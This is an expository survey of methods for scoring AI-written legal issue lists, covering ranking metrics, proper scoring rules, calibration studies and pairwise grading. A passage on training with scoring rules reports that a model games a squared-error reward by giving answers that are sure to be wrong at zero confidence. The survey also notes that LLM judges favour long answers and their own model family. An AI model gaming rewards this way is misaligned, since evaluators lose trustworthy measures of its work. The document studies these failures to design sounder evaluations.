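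In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose an as yet untested rubric for medical answers. They want premises to appear before the reasoning that uses them, and they give a low mark for coherence when the steps come in an unusable order. They also warn against equating efficiency with brevity, because explanation that clarifies uncertainty or safety has a purpose. A discount that leads answers to put every conclusion first could conflict with putting premises before reasoning.

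In the supplier's case, a writer might take the issues in the order a judge would consider them, starting with whether the customer accepted the software, then whether the set-off claim reduces the debt, then whether the supplier has sued in time, and ending with interest and costs. This memo scores 0.80, a fifth less than Complete, although the two have the same content. If the memo opens with a sentence saying that the supplier must sue within nine days, the deadline ranks first because issues are ranked by first mention, and the score returns to 1.00.

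Evaluators should probably score the priority an answer gives to issues separately from the order of its analysis. They can apply nDCG to the summary or to stated priorities, and check the order of the analysis with ordinary criteria, such as "deals with jurisdiction before the merits". If the document has no summary, or the assigned format requires a particular order, the experts should say so before anyone reads the answers and leave position out of the score.

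The best order also depends on the answer's purpose. A brief should address issues in the order in which the court will consider them, while advice to a client with nine days left before a deadline should start with that deadline, regardless of the textbook order.

### Ranked diagnoses

The closest evidence from professional work comes from medicine, because doctors often write a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Wei and colleagues tested 23 models on 625 difficult cases, most of them published in medical journals. Patients often had more than one condition, so one diagnosis was primary and the others secondary. The researchers calculated nDCG with a gain of 2 for the primary diagnosis, 1 for a secondary diagnosis and 0 for a wrong diagnosis.

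| Model | Primary diagnosis in the top ten | Primary diagnosis first | Mean reciprocal rank | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 51.5% | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.1% | 42.7% | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.3% | 29.3% | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 31.0% | 35.4 | 37.4 |

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The differences between the columns are more interesting. Llama 4 Scout included the correct diagnosis more often than Qwen2.5-VL-72B but put it first less often. Inclusion alone clearly favours Llama 4 Scout, while mean reciprocal rank slightly favours Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Across all 23 models, though, Wei and colleagues found a strong correlation between the measures that depend on order and those that don't, so models that find the right diagnosis usually also rank it well.

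The scores depend on how the evaluator matches diagnoses. The table uses codes from an international classification of diseases. When Wei and colleagues instead used a small language model to compare the meaning of the terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share in the top ten fell from 68.0% to 56.5%. Law has no comparable set of codes for issues, so matching would be at least as difficult.

Every list in this test had to contain ten entries, and wrong entries had no negative gain, so the results can't show whether a model would stop adding entries at the right point. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) tested models on clinical cases in Portuguese and English. Their top-five lists often included plausible diagnoses from the reference, but their F1 scores were only between 0.20 and 0.27. The length of the lists may partly explain the low scores, because a model that has to name five conditions can't be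 very precise when the reference contains only one or two.

A differential diagnosis also differs from a list of legal issues because its entries are usually rival explanations. Only one of them is right, so reciprocal rank makes sense. *RareLens* (2026) uses a similar measure for rare diseases, counting how often at least one of the top one, three or five candidates is correct. The supplier's issues don't compete, and a good lawyer has to deal with all of them. The doctors' lists are also ordered by likelihood, whereas a legal list should be ordered by importance, with a deadline that is unlikely to apply but would be fatal if it did placed near the top.

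### Ranked lists in law and software

Legal researchers already use the same measures to evaluate searches for statutes and past cases. *LegalMALR* (2026) evaluates a system for retrieving Chinese statutes with recall, reciprocal rank and nDCG for the first ten results, plus a measure of whether any correct statute appears. Its gains are either 0 or 1, so the statute that decides the case counts the same as one that supplies a definition. Its formula for reciprocal rank also treats a complete miss as a result at position eleven, so a miss scores 0.09 instead of zero.

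*A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (2026) looks for earlier Indian judgments that bear on a new case. It uses reciprocal rank as a quick check of whether a system finds at least one relevant judgment early, and measures recall separately on much longer lists, such as the top 600 candidates. This works for research, where a lawyer will read and filter the results, but a client who receives a memo has nobody else to filter it.

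Software engineering comes closer to scoring an issue list. In *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026), a language model suggested possible bugs in 13 projects, and two annotators reviewed the top ten in each, agreeing on 82% of them. Ranking by a language model scored higher on nDCG than ranking by fixed rules at every cut-off, with 9.90 against 9.40 for the first place and 11.98 against 11.61 for the first ten. These figures appear to be totals over the 13 projects, which would make the averages about 0.76 against 0.72 and 0.92 against 0.89. The gap was much larger for some individual projects. In one, the first real problem moved from about seventh place to first (a reciprocal rank of 0.14 against 1.00).

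No legal issue-spotting benchmark seems to score the order of the issues in this way. Xie and colleagues use F1, which is the same for any order. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* divides its issue points equally among all the issues in the tree. Shi and colleagues award some points for sequence, but they check whether the steps of an analysis follow the required order, not whether the most important issue comes first. BenGER's separate mark for emphasis is probably the closest equivalent, and it relies on a judge's overall impression.

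Measuring order in an existing benchmark would take little new judging, because the judge has already matched the answer's issues to the reference list. However, the benchmark usually lacks weights for the issues. If every issue counts equally, nDCG can show whether the material issues come before the immaterial ones, but an answer that lists the supplier's five issues with the deadline last still scores 1.00.

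## Scoring the likelihood or importance an answer gives each issue

An answer can state, for each issue, the probability that it is material. These probabilities can show that the supplier's deadline certainly matters and duress almost certainly doesn't, while a ranked list can only put the deadline ahead of duress. The evaluator then scores the probabilities against an expert panel's verdicts, much as a weather service checks its rain forecasts against whether it rained.

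This requires a fixed pool of issues, which the writer doesn't see. In the supplier's case, the pool contains the five material issues and the fifteen textbook ones. A judge matches each issue in the answer to the pool, and any issue the answer leaves out gets a probability of 0.

### Why an honest probability gets the best score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring system for the US Weather Bureau that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". His solution was to average the squared errors. For yes-or-no questions, the usual modern version is

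$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-y_i)^2,$$

where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the panel finds the issue material and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's own version also counts the error in the probability of "no", which doubles every score.)

Suppose a writer believes that an issue has a probability *p* of being material but states *q*. The expected penalty is

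$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the writer states, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the writer does best by being honest.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the *logarithmic score*, which for one issue is

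$$-\big[\,y\ln q+(1-y)\ln(1-q)\,\big].$$

Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and *y*, a writer who thought an issue 60% likely to be material would minimize the expected penalty by stating 100%.

A writer can also be honest and well calibrated without being useful. A writer is *calibrated* if, for example, about 25% of the issues they give a 25% chance turn out to be material. Five of the twenty issues in the supplier's pool are material, so a writer who gives every issue a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the supplier tell which five are material. This writer's Brier score is 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery say the aim of forecasting is to make predictions as definite as possible while keeping them calibrated.

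### Scores for the supplier's answers

None of the five sample answers states probabilities, so the table assigns 1 to every issue an answer raises and 0 to every issue it omits. The table also scores a blank page and a long list that gives 0.9 to each of the five real issues and 0.05 to each of the others. The logarithmic score would be infinite for any answer that omits a material issue, so the table raises probabilities below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers those above 0.99 to 0.99.

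| Answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Complete | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exhaustive | 0.75 | 3.46 |
| Exhaustive, sorted | 0.75 | 3.46 |
| Missed | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Long list with probabilities | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Blank page | 0.25 | 1.16 |

Both exhaustive answers score far worse than a blank answer because they present fifteen immaterial issues as certain. Complete scores best, as it should. But Missed beats Focused under both rules, because it omits one material issue while Focused omits two, and the rules treat the deadline and legal costs as equally important.

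The long list scores almost as well as Complete, although the supplier has to read about fifteen issues that don't arise. It is still much more useful than Exhaustive, because a reader could ignore everything marked 5%. Scoring probabilities penalizes a writer for failing to judge which issues matter, but not for length.

The Brier score is the safer choice for issue lists because the logarithmic score's penalty for omitting an issue depends mainly on an arbitrary lower limit on probability. Lowering that limit from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the penalty for one missed issue from 4.6 to 6.9.

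### Charging for each listed issue

If a writer leaves out an issue that has a probability *p* of being material, the expected penalty is *p*. Listing it honestly reduces this to *p*(1 − *p*), so the gain is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

The gain is never negative, so a writer has no reason to leave anything out. Even listing an issue with a 5% probability improves the expected total by 0.0025. To reward brevity, the evaluator has to apply a penalty for each listed issue. With a penalty of *k*, listing an issue improves the expected total only if *p*² is greater than *k*. A penalty of 0.04 makes an issue worth listing only if its probability is above 0.2.

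The penalty is the same whatever probability the writer states, so it doesn't distort the probabilities of the issues that remain. It also gives writers little reason to leave out material issues, because adding one still improves the score if the answer gives it a probability above about 0.02.

The size of the charge reflects how much the evaluator values the reader's time. With a charge of 0.04, the long list would still score higher than Focused because it covers interest and costs. It would score lower only if the charge were above about 0.11, and then no issue less than about 34% likely would be worth listing. That threshold is too strict for an unlikely but fatal risk, so the charge works better when important issues also have larger weights.

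### Weights must not depend on the verdict

An evaluator could put Focused ahead of Missed by multiplying each squared error by the issue's weight. However, the reference list has weights only for material issues, and giving every immaterial issue a weight of 1 would encourage exaggeration.

Suppose an issue gets weight *a* if the panel finds it material and *b* if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

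$$a\,p(1-q)^2+b\,(1-p)q^2,$$

and the probability that minimizes it is

$$q^*=\frac{a\,p}{a\,p+b(1-p)}.$$

With weights of 10 and 1, a writer who believes an issue has a 10% chance of being material gets the best expected score by stating 53%, and at 5%, by stating 34%. The writer would therefore make an unlikely issue such as duress look like a serious concern, which is the kind of padding the scheme should discourage.

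The weight must therefore be the same whichever way the panel decides. The experts can set it by asking how much the issue would matter to this client if the facts did raise it. They can use all the facts, including the nine days left to sue, but they must weight every issue in the pool, even those they expect to reject.

Suppose they keep the existing weights for the five real issues and give each of the other fifteen a weight of 4. The table shows total penalties, not averages.

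| Answer | Charge of 0.04 only | Fixed weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 2.12 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Complete | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Exhaustive (either order) | 15.80 | 60.00 | 60.80 |
| Missed | 1.16 | 10.00 | 10.16 |
| Long list with probabilities | 0.89 | 0.35 | 1.15 |

Fixed weights put Focused well ahead of Missed, whatever the weights of the fifteen textbook issues. They also make the charge more sensible. Listing an issue of weight *w* now gains *w* × *p*², so with the same charge, a minor issue needs a probability above 20% to be worth listing, while one of weight 10 needs only about 6%.

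Converting the result into a percentage can bring the problem back. An evaluator might divide each answer's Brier score by that of a blank page and subtract the result from 1. Focused would then get 0.60 and Missed 0.80, the same as on the plain count. But the blank page's score depends on how many issues the panel finds material, so the same error lowers the percentage more on some tasks than on others, depending on the panel's verdicts. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such *skill scores* are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. They cite a result that the benefit of dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it is better to add up the penalties over all tasks before dividing.

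### When a missed issue is worse than a false alarm

An evaluator may still want to penalize misses more than false alarms. Gneiting and Raftery describe a way to do this without rewarding exaggeration. Imagine many readers, each of whom looks into an issue only if its stated probability is above a personal threshold *t*. A reader who ignores a material issue loses 1 − *t*, and one who looks into an immaterial issue loses *t*. Spreading the thresholds evenly between 0 and 1 gives the Brier score:

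$$\int_q^1 2(1-t)\,dt=(1-q)^2,\qquad \int_0^q 2t\,dt=q^2.$$

The evaluator can instead give more weight to low thresholds, which suit cautious readers, and the rule stays proper. At the extreme, all readers are assumed to have the same threshold. If that threshold is 0.2, the rule deducts 0.8 for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm, which is the flat deduction with a break-even probability of 20%. This version is proper but not strictly proper, because any two stated probabilities on the same side of 20% get the same score.

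### Scoring stated importance

The answer could also rate each issue's importance on the same scale as the experts' weights, and the penalty for each issue would be the squared difference between the rating and the weight. The supplier's deadline is worth ten points, and any immaterial issue is worth zero. If Focused and Missed correctly rate the issues they include, Focused loses 2 points for omitting interest and costs, while Missed loses 100 for omitting the deadline. An answer that gives all twenty issues ten points loses 1,734.

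Under squared-error scoring, a writer does best by rating each issue at its expected importance, *m*. An issue with a 10% chance of being worth ten points should therefore be rated one. Listing an issue at this rating raises the expected score by *m*², so with a penalty of 0.25 per listed issue, an issue is worth listing if its expected importance is above half a point. Both a 6% chance of a decisive issue and a 60% chance of a minor one meet this threshold, which suits legal advice well.

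However, a rating of one could mean either a certain but minor issue or an unlikely fatal one. A client would want to know which, so the answer should state the probability as well. Squaring also exaggerates disagreements about major issues. Rating the deadline at five points adds a penalty of 25, more than the 16 for leaving out acceptance.

### What exactly is the writer predicting?

The prompt has to define the event that each probability refers to. "A 30% chance on set-off" could mean that the customer has a 30% chance of winning on that issue or that a panel has a 30% chance of finding it material.

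Predicting whether a court will rely on an issue works badly for early advice, although it may seem more objective. A court may never mention a deadline that the supplier has met, so an honest writer would give the deadline a probability near zero even though it is the decisive issue.

Scoring against the verdict of a panel majority fits the task better, but it rewards writers for predicting the panel rather than for being right. A writer who notices the clause about which court must hear disputes, but suspects that the experts overlooked it, can expect a better score by giving the issue a low probability. Writers therefore need to know that the experts will review unlisted issues before scoring.

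To reflect disagreement among the experts, the evaluator can score against the share of panel members who call an issue material instead of the majority verdict. If two of three do, a writer who states 0.67 has no penalty, compared with 0.11 against the majority verdict. If each of three experts independently has a 70% chance of calling an issue material, the best forecast is 0.70 for the share and 0.78 for the majority verdict. The listing charge works the same way for both.

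*DDX-TRACE* (2026), a medical benchmark for models that read images, similarly compares the probability a model gives its leading diagnosis with a score for how acceptable that diagnosis is. The score is graded rather than simply right or wrong.

If a panel rates issues as immaterial, material or decisive, an answer must give two probabilities for each issue, one that it is at least material and one that it is decisive. The penalty is the sum of the two squared errors. This is a simple form of the *ranked probability score*, and it is proper because sums of proper scores are proper. Unlike a score that treats the levels as unrelated categories, it gives some credit for being close. If the deadline is decisive, an answer that gives it a probability of 1 of being at least material and 0 of being decisive receives a penalty of 1, while an answer that leaves it out receives a penalty of 2.

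Three levels alone don't put Focused ahead of Missed, because both answers lose 2 points if Focused correctly marks the deadline as decisive. Multiplying the "decisive" error by four for every issue in the pool raises Missed's penalty to 5 and leaves Focused's at 2. The rule stays proper because the multiplier doesn't depend on the verdict.

### "Likely", "possible" and "high risk"

Lawyers usually express probabilities in words. Fore (2019), in *A Court Would Likely (60–75%) Find*, looked at the phrases that legal writing guides recommend or use in sample documents. "Probably" appeared in 13 guides and "likely" in seven. Such phrases have no generally accepted meaning, so Fore proposes a shared list that defines each one as a range of percentages.

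Rothkopf (2018), in *Litigation Superforecasting Survey Results Part 1*, reports 250 responses to a survey by a litigation funder that wants lawyers to express likelihood in percentages. Lawyers and clients took "significant likelihood" to mean anything from below 25% to nearly 100%. People who receive legal advice tended to read such phrases more optimistically than the lawyers who give it.

Language models interpret these words differently too. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions into probabilities. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but generally gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

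This matters if an LLM judge has to turn words into probabilities. Suppose an answer calls all twenty of the supplier's issues "possible". Its Brier score is 0.20 if the judge uses the human average for that word and 0.26 if it uses the models' average. A blank page scores 0.25, so whether this useless answer scores better than a blank page depends only on the conversion.

"High risk" is even harder to convert, because it may refer to the chance of a problem, the harm it would cause, or both. A lawyer might reasonably call a 10% chance of losing $400,000 a high risk. If the judge records this as an 80% probability, the lawyer loses points for overconfidence. In medicine, Harris, Jenkins and colleagues (2022) found that ear, nose and throat surgeons preferred labels of this kind for describing surgical risks, but interpretations varied considerably among both surgeons and laypeople. *Anthropomimetic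 Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an event's severity and frequency also affect how people use and understand such phrases.

The evaluator should therefore ask for a percentage and a separate rating of importance. These can go in a table after the memo, so that the memo still reads like ordinary legal advice. But the listing charge must also count the issues in the memo, or a writer could avoid it by submitting a short table with a padded memo.

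### Issues outside the pool

Averaging only over the issues an answer lists would be a serious mistake. Missed omits the deadline, but it would get a perfect 0 because all four issues it lists are material. A writer could also improve a poor average by inventing absurd issues and giving each a probability of 0. A fixed pool prevents both problems, because the omitted deadline still counts and the invented issues don't change the divisor.

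When the experts add a valid issue to the pool during their review, such as the court clause, answers that didn't mention it count as giving it a probability of 0. An answer that invents an issue the experts reject should still receive the listing penalty and a penalty for the probability it stated, but the invented issue shouldn't increase the divisor.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, gives models a fixed list of candidates plus an entry called "OTHER", and requires the probabilities to add up to 1. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) points out that without such an entry, the probabilities don't allow for the correct answer being missing from the list. Several legal issues can be present at once, so their probabilities shouldn't have to add up to 1. In the supplier's case they should add up to about five. A legal version of "OTHER"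 could be the probability that the experts will find a material issue the answer hasn't raised.

### How well do language models state probabilities?

The evidence is mixed, and results depend heavily on the model and the task. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unanswerable, and had them state their confidence in each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

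More recent models can still be badly overconfident on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

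The model's stated chances were much better for ranking problems than as probabilities. It gave a higher chance to a problem it solved than to one it didn't about 71% of the time. With issue lists, a model could likewise correctly rank the deadline first and duress last but still get a poor Brier score. An evaluator who cares only about priorities should score the order instead.

On more routine questions, stated probabilities can be very reliable. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* found that GPT-6 Sol was correct whenever it gave an answer a probability of at least 0.90. It gave probabilities that high on almost all of the exam questions and 44% of the harder diagnostic cases.

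The model that makes the best decisions doesn't always give the best probabilities. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested five models, including Jev, which is designed to output probabilities. Jev ranked fourth for choosing the right action but had the best Brier score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly worse Brier score than a model that gave every action the same probability, though the difference could be due to chance.

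The legal evidence is less encouraging. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), models rated their confidence in legal conclusions from 1 to 10. Their accuracy fell on cases involving modern statutes, but their average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 9 made up 6.7% of all answers from ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, 15.0% from Perplexity AI and 31.7% from Meta AI. These figures don't measure calibration directly, and they concern whether a conclusion is right, not whether an issue is material.

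### Training models with a scoring rule

Training can improve calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model to give an answer and a confidence *q*. Their reward was

$$y-(q-y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is also exactly how much an issue lowers the total Brier penalty when an answer lists it instead of leaving it out, so the same incentives should apply to issue lists.

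Damani and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On questions that require combining several passages of text, the gap was 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On other kinds of questions, the new reward cut the gap from 0.46 to 0.21.

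Small changes to the reward can ruin it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model on the squared error alone, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. A model can get a perfect score under this reward by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and assigning them a confidence of 0. Similarly, if a score is averaged over the issues listed, a model could exploit it by listing absurd issues and giving each a probability of 0.

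Doubling the squared error while keeping the reward for correctness is also risky. The expected reward for an honest answer is then

$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1),$$

which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. On one set of hard questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with Damani and colleagues' reward and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. A model trained this way on issue lists could learn to omit any issue that it thought less likely than not to be material, including a possible deadline.

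Other researchers have varied the method. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a Brier penalty in ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

The experiment most similar to scoring an issue list is in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with a probability, and more than one could be correct. Adding a Brier penalty, averaged over the three diagnoses, reduced the calibration gap for the first diagnosis from 0.16 to 0.01, and the model found almost as many correct diagnoses as before.

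The model always had to list three diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would stop at the right point. On another task, each question had one correct answer. The model's probabilities tended to add up to 1 even though it often left that answer out. This tendency would be harmful in law. If a model gave each of the supplier's five real issues a probability of 0.2, its Brier score would be 0.16, worse than Focused's, even though it had identified exactly the right issues.

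Nobody seems to have published a test of this design on legal issues, in which a model gives each issue a probability and a panel decides whether the issue is material. A first test would need little new expert work, because Wang and colleagues' expert labels for issues in Malaysian contract cases could serve as the panel's verdicts. Asking models for a probability instead of a yes or no would show how well calibrated they are on materiality, but not whether a penalty for listing issues leads them to write better memos.

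## Comparing whole answers in pairs

All the designs so far divide an answer into issues or criteria and score the parts. In *pairwise judgement*, a grader reads two whole answers to the same task and says which is better. The grader doesn't need a reference list, weights or a rule about irrelevant material.

The question put to graders varies. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 contracts professors which of two answers they would rather give to a student. For the supplier's case, a sensible question is which memo the grader would rather receive with nine days left to sue.

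A grader who reads whole answers can mark an answer down for padding that no criterion covers. A grader comparing Complete with Exhaustive has to read past duress and mistake in Exhaustive to find the deadline, and may prefer Complete for that reason alone. Graders can also reward a valid point that the experts overlooked, such as the clause about which court must hear disputes. In the medical training experiments, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's shorter answers.

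But graders don't have to judge this way. A grader in a hurry may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and one who dislikes long memos may prefer Focused to Complete, even though Complete adds two issues the client would want.

### From comparisons to a ranking

Five answers make ten pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Evaluators usually collect only some of the possible comparisons and combine them with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer a strength *θ*. The probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* is

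$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}, \qquad s = e^{\theta}.$$

Software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose lawyers prefer Complete to the sorted exhaustive list in 75% of comparisons, and the sorted list to Missed in 80%. Setting *s* to 12 for Complete, 4 for the sorted list and 1 for Missed fits these results exactly, because 12/16 is 75% and 4/5 is 80%. The model then predicts that Complete would beat Missed in 12 out of 13 comparisons, or 92%, even if nobody has compared the two.

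Suppose further comparisons give Focused an *s* of 8 and Exhaustive an *s* of 2. By convention, the values of *θ* average zero.

| Answer | *s* | *θ* | Average win rate against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 | 1.16 | 78% |
| Focused | 8 | 0.75 | 69% |
| Exhaustive, sorted | 4 | 0.06 | 51% |
| Exhaustive | 2 | −0.64 | 34% |
| Missed | 1 | −1.33 | 18% |

A supplier might want this ranking, but it comes out this way only because the invented lawyers prefer selective answers. Scores from pairwise comparison depend entirely on what the graders prefer, whereas the other designs fix an answer's score once someone has matched its issues to the list. Graders who equate length with quality would put both exhaustive answers at the top.

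### How JudgmentBench compared pairs with rubrics

*JudgmentBench* provides the best evidence on pairwise judgement in law. Yang and colleagues had lawyers grade the same kinds of answers with rubrics and by comparing them in pairs. The 30 tasks came from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 about transactions and 14 about litigation. Some resemble issue-spotting, such as finding the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. Others involve drafting a clause or a checklist.

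The researchers needed answers whose quality ranking they knew in advance, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt for each answer set six qualities to the same level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience confirmed that the differences were realistic for junior lawyers' work. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for every task, so two lawyers rarely saw the same answer.

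Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
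| Individual comparisons that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the first row, the researchers pooled all the judgements on a task, using the Bradley-Terry model for pairs and average scores for rubrics. The second row uses individual judgements without pooling. For rubrics, it shows how often the higher-level answer in a pair got the higher score, with a tie counted as half.

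A single lawyer therefore picked the intended winner about 67% of the time. The correlation is much higher because it pools between 11 and 23 judgements for each pair of levels in each task, and individual errors tend to cancel out. The pooled preferences ranked the excellent level above the intermediate one in 97% of tasks, compared with 57% for the average rubric scores. An evaluator who has one lawyer compare two memos should expect accuracy closer to 67%.

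Pooling didn't help the rubrics much because most criteria failed to separate the levels, which more graders can't fix. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

The advantage of pairs was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years of experience, who favoured the higher level in 55.7% of paired comparisons and 50.6% of rubric comparisons. That group had only seven members, so the difference may not mean much.

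### Language models as pairwise judges

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight LLM judges. All eight favoured the higher level more often when comparing answers in pairs than when scoring with the rubric. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
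| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

These figures make several models look like better judges than the lawyers, but the higher-level answer was almost always longer. A high score could therefore come from careful reading or just from a preference for longer answers. In the lawyers' comparisons, always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The two Claude judges were also grading another Claude model's work, and LLM judges tend to favour models from their own family.

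Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's poor result with the rubric.

| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent level had the lowest total. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks in which excellent beat intermediate from 37% to 83%. For the human graders, the same change raised it only from 57% to 63%.

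As the judge, GPT-5.4 had to count every occurrence of a fault, and longer answers have more places to find one. It may have been too strict, or the longer answers may have contained more irrelevant material and more errors. We can't tell which from the totals, because answers were labeled "excellent" based on the prompt that produced them, not on an expert's assessment.

### Do pairs resist padding?

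Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by reversing which answer in each pair was longer. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs they had seen before. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same number of words. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer had about 3,000.

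The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs. After the reversal, they preferred it in only 43.7%.

To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that the other differences between the answers had not changed. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else, then

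$$0.5+Q+L=0.703, \qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437,$$

so *L* is 13.3 percentage points and *Q* is 7.0. About 66% of the original advantage above chance was therefore associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Completeness was one of the six qualities that the prompts varied, so the excellent answers were supposed to cover more, which takes more words. Tripling the length may also have improved the rewritten answers, because a model expanding an intermediate memo from 1,000 words to 3,000 could add useful analysis as well as padding.

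Which answer is longer seems to matter more than how much longer it is. In the original comparisons, lawyers favoured the higher level 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If this holds for padded lists, adding twenty immaterial issues may help an answer little more than adding five, but even a modest amount of padding could help.

The supplier's case shows how much this could matter. If length multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points, the two results imply a factor of about 1.75 for the longer answer. We can apply this factor to the invented lawyers' preferences above, assuming those preferences took no account of length.

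| Pair | Without the length effect | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete beats the sorted list | 75% | 63% |
| Focused beats the sorted list | 67% | 53% |
| Complete beats Focused | 60% | 72% |

The padded list still loses, though it now almost ties with Focused. The length effect also helps Complete against Focused, which is legitimate if the extra length is useful. A length effect above 3 would put the sorted list ahead of Complete. So padded answers lose pairwise comparisons only as long as graders dislike irrelevant issues more than they like long answers.

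Salinas and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,918 comparisons of answers to contract-law questions. Of the seven text features they measured, only length was significantly associated with winning more often. But language models' answers beat those of the professors' peers by more than the seven features together could predict, so the preference probably also reflected content.

Neither study added immaterial issues to a good answer. Yang and colleagues even prompted the model not to pad its responses. There seems to be no published test of whether lawyers comparing answers in pairs would prefer Complete to the same memo with fifteen textbook issues added.

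### Objections to the comparison with rubrics

Yang and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, and that experienced lawyers may recognize qualities they can't list in advance. But they accept that the supplied rubrics may have been a poor measure of the differences the researchers created, and they don't conclude that pairs should replace rubrics. The lawyers may also have saved time by relying on shortcuts such as length. Few people could check in less than two minutes whether every issue in two long memos really arises.

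Nagl calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers by quality. In *JudgmentBench*, all six qualities rose and fell together. But real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and a rubric is designed to record those differences. The Focused and Missed answers, for example, each contain something the other lacks.

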